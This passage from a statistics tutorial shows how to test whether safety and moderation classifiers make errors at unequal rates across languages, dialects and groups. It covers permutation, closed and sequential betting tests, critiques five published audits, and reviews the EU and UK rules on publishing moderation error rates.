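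Closed testing is an exact remedy. The auditor reports a gap only if a test rejects every combination of null hypotheses that includes "no gap here", each with a shuffle that is valid for that combination. With three groups this is easy, since two equal pairs imply that all three groups are equal. The auditor reports a gap between A and C if both of these tests reject at the 5% level:

- the test of all three groups, shuffling all 30 messages (p = 0.027)
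- the test of A against C, shuffling only their 20 messages (p = 0.033)

Both tests reject, so the procedure finds a difference between A and C. Bonferroni's method would have tripled the p-value from 0.033 to 0.098, so it would have missed the difference at the 5% level. The procedure keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. If all three rates are equal, a false alarm requires the first test to reject, which has at most a 5% chance. If only one pair is equal, only that pair can produce a false alarm, and its test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting.

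With four groups, the combinations also include "A equals B, and C equals D", which the auditor tests by shuffling within each pair. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of groups, so for ten groups it is simpler to shuffle only the pair being compared and apply Holm's method to the p-values.

### Intersections and cut-offs chosen afterwards

Four dialects, three age bands and two genders make 24 intersections, such as young women who write in one dialect. Including groups defined by only one or two of these attributes brings the total to 59. The maximum method can test them all together. The auditor shuffles the attributes among writers, keeping each writer's three attributes together so that the overlaps between groups stay intact. This tests whether flags are unrelated to all three attributes.

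If one dialect has a high FPR, so will most intersections that include it. To find out whether gender matters as well, the auditor should shuffle gender within each dialect and age band. Many intersections will also have too few flags for a useful test.

Searching for a cut-off is a form of multiple testing too. Suppose an auditor tries every age that leaves at least 10% of messages on each side and reports the most significant split as if it were the only one tested. In large samples, a nominal 5% test then gives a false alarm nearly half the time. Repeating the whole search in every shuffle and keeping the largest statistic from each corrects for this.

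The same applies if the classifier returns scores and the auditor picks the flagging threshold with the largest gap. The null hypothesis is then stronger, because the shuffle is exact only if benign messages from both groups have the same score distribution, not just the same FPR at one threshold.

Alternatively, the auditor can search for a subgroup in one half of the data and test it in the other half, though this reduces power. Hemerik also describes methods that give a lower bound on the number of false hypotheses in every possible set of hypotheses. With high probability all the bounds are correct at once, so the auditor can choose a set after seeing the results.

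### A subgroup search with two tests

*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) automates the search for groups whose errors differ. The algorithm takes a model's errors and a list of attributes, splits the data where the errors differ most significantly, and repeats the search within each part. It uses a Bonferroni correction and comes in two versions, one with a permutation test and one with a fluctuation test. The fluctuation test sorts cases by an attribute such as age, adds up their errors in that order, and checks whether the running total moves too far from zero. Its cut-off comes from a large-sample approximation.

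In simulations with five yes-or-no attributes and no real effect, the permutation version raised a false alarm in 3.2% to 5.4% of data sets and the fluctuation version in 2.0% to 4.6%. The target was 5%, so both did well. Their power was very different. These are the results for 500 cases in two equal groups, where one group's predictions were shifted:

| Shift in predictions | Power, permutation version | Power, fluctuation version |
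|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 88% | 100% |

The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the choice of statistic probably accounts for most of it. The permutation version compares average squared errors, while the fluctuation version sums signed errors. A shift of 0.2 moves the average signed error by 0.2 but the average squared error by only 0.2², or 0.04. The simulated errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, so, ignoring rounding in the simulation, the shift is 0.4 standard deviations of the signed error but only about 0.11 of the squared error. A test on squared errors would need roughly 12 times as much data to detect the same shift.

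Another simulation supports this explanation. In it, the groups differed only in how widely their errors spread, a difference that squared errors do capture. The permutation version found a problem in 94% of data sets and the fluctuation version in 86%. Shuffling therefore does not cause the low power, and an auditor could shuffle group labels and compare signed errors instead.

The distinction matters for a safety classifier if an audit pools benign and harmful messages. If false positives are coded as 1 and misses as −1, squaring turns both into 1, so a group with many false positives and few misses can look the same as a group with few false positives and many misses. If the audit covers only benign messages, every error is 0 or 1, and squaring doesn't change the values.

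A search may also find a subgroup that is not the cause of the errors. When Debelak penalised one essay topic that was more popular with one gender, the fluctuation version detected a problem in every data set but identified the right attribute in only 66% of them.

### Looking at the data repeatedly

If an auditor adds a batch of messages each month and tests everything collected so far, each test is another chance of a false alarm. At a nominal 5% level, with equal batches and a normal test statistic, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8% after two tests, 14% after five and 19% after ten. It approaches 100% if the testing continues indefinitely. Testing only each month's new messages doesn't help, since 12 independent tests at 5% give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

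In *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues ran repeated permutation tests on credit, income and health insurance data, at significance levels from 1% to 10%. Without correcting for repeated testing, the permutation tests sometimes found a gap faster than the paper's proposed method, but only in settings where the uncorrected tests had a false-alarm rate above 50%.

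The practice is common elsewhere. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2021) cites a survey in which over 55% of psychologists admitted to adding data until the results looked good.

An auditor who plans repeated tests in advance can divide the 5% significance level among them, for example by testing at 2.5% the first time, 1.25% the second and so on. Chugg and colleagues found that this method usually took longer to detect a gap than a test designed for continuous monitoring.

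### Betting on pairs of messages

Such a test can take the form of a game. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and takes one benign message from each group at a time. Let x_A and x_B be 1 if the classifier flags the message and 0 if it doesn't. After each pair, the auditor's wealth W changes to

W_new = W_old × (1 + λ(x_A − x_B)),

where λ is the bet, between −½ and ½. A positive λ is a bet that the classifier flags group A more often. The auditor may choose λ from all the earlier pairs, but has to fix it before seeing the next one.

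If the two FPRs are equal, x_A − x_B averages zero, so no betting strategy can make wealth grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and reject at the 5% level as soon as wealth reaches 20. Chugg and colleagues choose λ with a learning algorithm that bets more on whichever group has had more flags so far.

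This protection has a cost in power. Suppose the messages in the running example arrive in 1,000 pairs. In 89 the classifier flags only A's message, in 59 only B's, and in six both. A steady bet of 0.2 on group A, which is close to the best choice in hindsight, gives

1.2⁸⁹ × 0.8⁵⁹ = 21.

But an auditor who didn't know the direction in advance would have had to put half the dollar on each group and would have ended with about $11. That isn't enough to reject the null hypothesis, although Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.0166.

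If the true rates are 9.5% and 6.5%, this two-way bet takes about 1,200 pairs on average to reach 20. It needs about 1,700 pairs for an 80% chance of rejecting, compared with 1,350 messages per group for Fisher's test. A strategy that must estimate the bet size from the data will generally take longer.

The game adapts to several kinds of audit:

- With five groups, the auditor can play four games, each between neighbours on a list, and reject equality of all five when any game's wealth reaches 4 × 20 = 80.
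- To ignore gaps smaller than a tolerance, the auditor subtracts the tolerance from each difference and plays one game in each direction, with a target of 40.
- If messages enter the sample with unequal but known probabilities, the auditor can weight the outcomes. Uneven weights force smaller bets and slow the test down.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) also tests a deployed classifier against a tolerance, using one item at a time from a fixed pool to save queries. It includes score-based tests for auditors who can see the scores, but only as proxies for a test of the classifier's decisions.

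The betting test remains valid if an update changes both groups' FPRs equally, but not if one user supplies many messages, because that user's earlier flags help predict later ones. Taking one message per user avoids this problem.

### A sequential test for two proportions

Turner and colleagues instead base their bets on estimated error rates. Before each pair, the auditor uses the earlier pairs to estimate group A's FPR as a and group B's as b, with average c. The auditor then multiplies the wealth by one factor for each message. For a flagged message, the factor is a/c in group A and b/c in group B. For an unflagged message, it is (1 − a)/(1 − c) in group A and (1 − b)/(1 − c) in group B.

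With estimates of 9.5% for group A and 6.5% for group B, a pair with a flag only in A multiplies wealth by 1.21, and a pair with a flag only in B multiplies it by 0.80. A pair with no flags leaves wealth almost unchanged.

A short calculation shows why the test is exact. If both groups have a true FPR of r, the expected factors are

- r × a/c + (1 − r) × (1 − a)/(1 − c) for group A
- r × b/c + (1 − r) × (1 − b)/(1 − c) for group B.

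Since c is the average of a and b, these two numbers average 1. Two positive numbers with an average of 1 have a product of at most 1, so wealth can't grow on average, whatever r is and however poor the estimates are. Ville's inequality then bounds the probability that wealth ever reaches a given threshold.

Bad estimates reduce only the test's power. In simulations, when planned for 80% power, the test used about as many messages on average as Fisher's test would need. The auditor has to allow for more than that average, because some runs take much longer.

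The paper applies the method to a Swedish trial of when to induce labour. Doctors stopped the trial early after six stillbirths among 1,379 women in the later group and none among 1,381 in the earlier group. Fisher's p-value was about 0.015, but it was calculated as if the sample size had been fixed in advance, which it wasn't. The order of births wasn't available, so Turner and colleagues simulated 1,000 possible orders. In every simulated order, a version of their test that used earlier estimates of the stillbirth rate and the difference between the groups would have stopped the trial before the sixth stillbirth.

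### Betting on the shuffles

Betting can also save computing time in an ordinary permutation test. In *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting*, Fischer and Ramdas (2024) keep the data fixed and draw shuffles one at a time, betting on whether each will be at least as extreme as the real data.

The boldest strategy stakes everything on "no" each time. If none of the first t − 1 shuffles was as extreme as the real data, the chance under the null hypothesis that shuffle t is less extreme too is t/(t + 1), so a fair bet multiplies wealth by (t + 1)/t. After 19 wins in a row, wealth is

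2/1 × 3/2 × … × 20/19 = 20,

and the auditor can reject at the 5% level. A single loss leaves nothing. In the running example, this strategy would succeed 73% of the time, the same as an ordinary test with 19 shuffles.

More cautious strategies can still reject after some losses. The paper recommends one that rejects after 39 shuffles if none is as extreme as the real data, and within 200 if at most five are. In simulations at the 5% level, its power was close to that of an ordinary test with 1,000 shuffles, and it usually stopped sooner. However, its p-values tend to be larger, and it may miss results whose full permutation p-value is only just below 5%.

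This method allows an auditor to stop shuffling at any time, but not to keep adding messages. An auditor who reran it each month on all the data collected so far would still be testing repeatedly, and would need one of the tests that bet on the messages themselves.

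## Judging a published audit

People who read a published audit can rarely see the messages behind it. They can still find most of its weaknesses by asking eight questions, in this order:

1. Which error rate does the audit compare? A flag rate is not an error rate, and an FPR gives no information about misses.
2. Whose messages are they? The groups may be people who wrote the messages, people the messages mention, or languages. Check how the auditor decided which group each message belongs to.
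3. What did the auditor shuffle or resample? For an error rate, it should be the messages in that rate's denominator.
4. What was the independent unit? Messages from one user, document or template should move together. Hartmann and colleagues mention a hate speech data set in which a single author wrote 90% of the racist tweets.
5. How did messages get into the sample? Look for any step where a flag, a report or an appeal changed a message's chance of selection.
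6. Who labelled the messages? Check how often the labellers agreed and whether they could see the classifier's verdict.
7. How many comparisons did the auditor make? Count every group, error rate, classifier and threshold.
8. Is there a confidence interval for the gap? Separate intervals for each group are no substitute. In the running example, the 95% Wilson intervals (a standard type for a single rate) are 7.8% to 11.5% for group A and 5.1% to 8.2% for group B. They overlap, yet Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.0166.

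### Five recent audits

Hartmann and colleagues tested moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, studied four filters that remove text from training data and three guardrail models that screen prompts and outputs. Sabadin and colleagues ran five open systems on test cases in eleven languages. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* rebuilds a research classifier for TikTok clips from its published description and examines the result. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, scored real tweets in two dialects with a public toxicity model.

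The main comparisons in all five are unpaired, unlike those of Kim and colleagues on dialect and *Same Sentence, Different Construct* on identity terms.

| Audit | Groups | Sample | Rate compared | Test or interval for group rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann and colleagues | Eight groups that messages mention | Four benchmark data sets, half hateful | FPR and FNR | None |
| Stranisci and colleagues | Gender and region of people that sentences mention | 72,659 web sentences that at least one filter flagged | Flag rate | Wilson intervals and p-values adjusted for the false discovery rate |
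| Sabadin and colleagues | Languages of written test cases | 882–973 harmless and 138–145 hateful cases per language | FPR and FNR | Wilson intervals and a permutation test |
| *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* | Language that software detected in each clip | 790 clips, 200 of them safe | FPR and FNR | Wilson intervals and Fisher's test with Holm's correction |
| Ghimire | Dialect that a model inferred for each tweet | 10,000 tweets per dialect | Average score, and FPR if every tweet is benign | None |

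Only the last two use material that real users posted and group it by how those users speak or write.

### Gaps too large to need a test

ToxiGen, a partly machine-written data set, includes 200 hateful and 200 non-hateful statements about Jewish people. Hartmann and colleagues report that Google's service flagged 385 of these 400 statements. Since only 200 were hateful, it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the others, a false positive rate of at least 92.5%, compared with 39.1% on ToxiGen as a whole. Sampling luck can't explain a difference that large, so a p-value would add nothing.

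An exact test would be more useful for the smaller gaps. Perspective's overall FPR on ToxiGen was 1.2%, and only 101 of the non-hateful statements concern women. At that rate, about one of those statements would be falsely flagged, so one more flag would double the group's FPR and one fewer would reduce it to zero.

Eight groups, five services and two error rates also make 80 comparisons on ToxiGen alone. About four of these would be significant at the 5% level even if no gap existed. An auditor could test them jointly using Westfall and Young's permutation method, keeping the five services' verdicts on each item together in every shuffle.

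A permutation test cannot make the items representative of real traffic. Hartmann and colleagues used only items on which at least three annotators agreed, which may have removed more of the difficult messages about some groups than about others. They ran a separate experiment that swapped identity terms within sentences, partly because some groups may have more borderline items. They do give intervals for that experiment, based on Student's t distribution.

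The gap Ghimire reports is also too large to be chance. The model's average toxicity score was 0.279 for tweets in African American English and 0.148 for tweets in standard English. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, these averages limit the gap's standard error to 0.0058 with 10,000 independent tweets per group, and the gap is more than 22 times that. Even if clustering by user multiplied the gap's variance by 100, the gap would still be significant at the 5% level.

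The audit's weakness is that nobody checked which tweets were toxic. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 were benign, while acknowledging that some might not be. Suppose the model gave toxic tweets an average score of 0.9 and benign ones 0.1, whatever the dialect. The published averages would then arise without any bias if 22% of the first group's tweets and 6% of the second's were toxic. Those percentages are hypothetical, and earlier research makes some dialect bias likely, but this data can't distinguish bias from a real difference in toxicity.

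The dialect labels have a similar problem. They came from another model, and Ghimire kept only tweets that it assigned to a dialect with over 80% confidence. Some words may both raise the toxicity score and influence the dialect label, and an exact test could not fix either problem.

### Comparing sentences that a filter already flagged

Stranisci and colleagues found that one filter, a list of sexual words from Shutterstock, flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Llama Guard, Meta's guardrail model, flagged 38.1% and 21.5%, respectively. These are flag rates rather than error rates, so part of each gap may reflect a difference in how much harmful text the two sets contain.

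Selection is a bigger concern. A sentence entered this comparison only if at least one of the four filters, which include the word list, had flagged it. Suppose there are 1,000 web sentences about each group, and the word list flags 50 in each. The other filters flag another 50 sentences about cisgender people but only another 15 about transgender people. The word list's flag rates in the sample are then 50% (50 of 100) for cisgender people and 77% (50 of 65) for transgender people. This is almost exactly the published gap, even though the word list flags 5% of the web sentences about each group.

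The example shows only that the published rates can't rule this out, not that it happened. Some of the gap might also carry over to the guardrails, because their classifications agree more with the word list's than with the other filters'.

The audit correctly resampled whole documents in its bootstrap, but it used the bootstrap only to measure agreement between systems. Its Wilson intervals for flag rates treat sentences as independent. This could matter for the largest gap in the study, where Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central America and 26.2% of those mentioning other regions. A rate that high might come from many near-identical web pages.

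An exact test could treat each document, or each set of copied pages, as one unit. But it would still test the wrong question, whether flag rates are equal among sentences that at least one filter had flagged. A better comparison would include sentences that no filter flagged. Stranisci and colleagues have 257,210 such sentences from the same documents, and used them to see which categories of harm the filters miss.

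Two annotators also judged 500 sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of the content that filters flagged and 91.3% of what guardrails flagged. These figures don't estimate how often the systems are wrong on ordinary web text, because the sample deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed. The annotators agreed on 85% of sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46.

### Recomputing a gap that depends on 12 clips

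*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* gives the counts behind its largest gap in false positive rate, so a reader can check the test. The classifier wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe clips with no confidently detected language (16.7%) and 4 of 46 safe English clips (8.7%).

There are 40,475,358 ways to place six flags among 58 clips:

| Flags among the 12 clips | Arrangements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,366,819 | 23.1% |
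| 1 | 16,449,048 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 10,770,210 | 26.6% |
| 3 | 3,339,600 | 8.3% |
| 4 or more | 549,681 | 1.4% |

Two or more flags fall among the 12 clips in 36.2% of arrangements, which is the one-sided p-value. Adding the arrangements with no flags there gives a two-sided p-value of 0.594, which matches the published 0.59. (Doubling the one-sided value gives 0.72.)

With six flags in total, the result would have been significant only if at least four had fallen among the 12 clips. The exact 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.17 to 17, so the data are compatible with a large disparity in either direction. The paper estimates that the test had about 11% power and rightly treats the result as inconclusive, not as evidence that the classifier is fair. However, it attributes the lack of significance to the overlap between the groups' Wilson intervals, which isn't a reliable rule,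 as the running example shows.

This audit already uses an exact test, but it lacks data. The clips have no uploader information, so nobody can check whether several of the 58 came from one account. The group of 12 is a leftover category rather than a community of speakers.

The audit found clearer differences earlier in the process, where it could use all 790 clips. The classifier reads only the first 64 word pieces (words or fragments of words) of a clip's speech and on-screen text. The median Vietnamese clip keeps 57.4% of its text under this limit and the median English clip keeps 76.2%, a difference with an adjusted p-value of 0.042. This is evidence of unequal input, but the audit didn't include retraining the classifier with a higher limit, so it can't show whether the lost text changes any verdict.

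### An audit that used a permutation test

Published audits of safety classifiers rarely use permutation tests to compare error rates, but Sabadin and colleagues did. For each system, they measured the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest error rates and compared it with the gaps from 5,000 shuffles. They moved all test cases from the same template together.

These are their results for missed hate speech that contains no slurs or explicit insults:

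| System | Largest gap between languages | Average gap after shuffling | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 45.7 points | 19.7 points | < 0.001 |
| Toxicity classifier | 35.7 points | 23.3 points | 0.03 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 57.1 points | 22.7 points | < 0.001 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 68.6 points | 23.5 points | < 0.001 |
| PolyGuard | 39.3 points | 12.7 points | < 0.001 |

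The raw gaps need a test because chance alone can produce large ones. If the toxicity classifier had worked equally well in all eleven languages, the best and worst results would still have differed by 23 points on average (third column).

Clustering accounts for much of this. Each language has about 140 of these hateful cases, but they come from only about 20 templates, which makes the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would be if the cases were independent. Since 1.7² is about 2.9, the 140 cases provide roughly as much information as 50 independent ones.

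On harmless messages, the two larger guard models' gaps were no bigger than expected by chance (p = 0.52 and 0.50). An audit that reported only FPRs would have missed the models' large disparities in protection. It could also have ranked the languages backwards. For example, the keyword list flagged no harmless messages in Hindi written in Latin script, but it also missed all the hateful ones, because its Hindi entries are in a different script.

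Five systems and two error rates make ten main tests. The toxicity classifier's gap, with a p-value of 0.03, would not be significant after Holm's correction, but the other gaps in the table would be. Each test also covers all eleven languages at once, so a rejection doesn't show which languages differ.

The shuffle is exact if templates are exchangeable across languages when a system serves every language equally. That is doubtful here, because the test suites are not translations of one another, and only the English one includes reclaimed slurs. Shuffling templates within each type of test case would remove the second problem. It couldn't tell a language that the system reads badly from one whose templates happen to be harder. The test cases are also not real users' messages. (The authors work for or advise a company that develops harm-detection systems, though they tested none of its products.)

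Sabadin and colleagues also warn about the usual bootstrap interval for the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. In their simulations with ten groups, it contained a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time, instead of 95%. They recommend reporting the permutation p-value along with an interval for the worst-served group's error rate.

Two other studies apply permutation tests to related questions. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compares types of Reddit community by shuffling labels among whole communities, which is the right unit, but it tests how toxic the communities are, not how often the toxicity detector errs. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* uses 50 shuffles to test whether the classifier's internal representation of a clip's text reveals the clip's language. It does, with a p-value of about 0.02, the lowest that 50 shuffles allow.

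### What the law requires platforms to publish

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services, except those run by small companies, to report on their content moderation at least once a year. The reports must include indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error for any automated tools they use. Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report these indicators separately for each official language of the member states.

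The Act doesn't require a breakdown by dialect or any other user group, a confidence interval, or a significance test. It also doesn't cover languages that are not official in a member state, such as Arabic and Hindi, the two in which Sabadin and colleagues found that the guard models missed the most hate speech.

A table of error rates by language is easy to misread on its own. Suppose a platform reviews 400 messages in each of 20 languages, and the true error rate is 10% in all of them. According to simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, the highest and lowest published rates would differ by 5.6 percentage points on average.

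Articles 34 and 35 also require very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, and Article 40(4) lets approved researchers request data to study those risks. An auditor could use Article 40(4) to request the user-level records that a clustered test needs. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover separate moderation services such as Perspective, even when large platforms depend on them.

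The UK's Online Safety Act imposes no fixed duty to publish error rates by language or group, and it doesn't require significance tests. Sections 9 and 11 require services to assess the risks from illegal content and the risks to children. Under section 77, the regulator, Ofcom, sends certain larger services a notice each year that specifies what their transparency reports must contain, so Ofcom's choices determine how much the public learns about classifier errors.

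Sabadin and colleagues want regulators in both places to require risk assessments that report performance by language. Such reports would be much more useful if they included the number of messages behind each rate, how the platform selected them for review, and how many users sent them. Anyone could run Fisher's test using just the rates and message counts. The selection method and number of users would help readers judge whether to trust the result.
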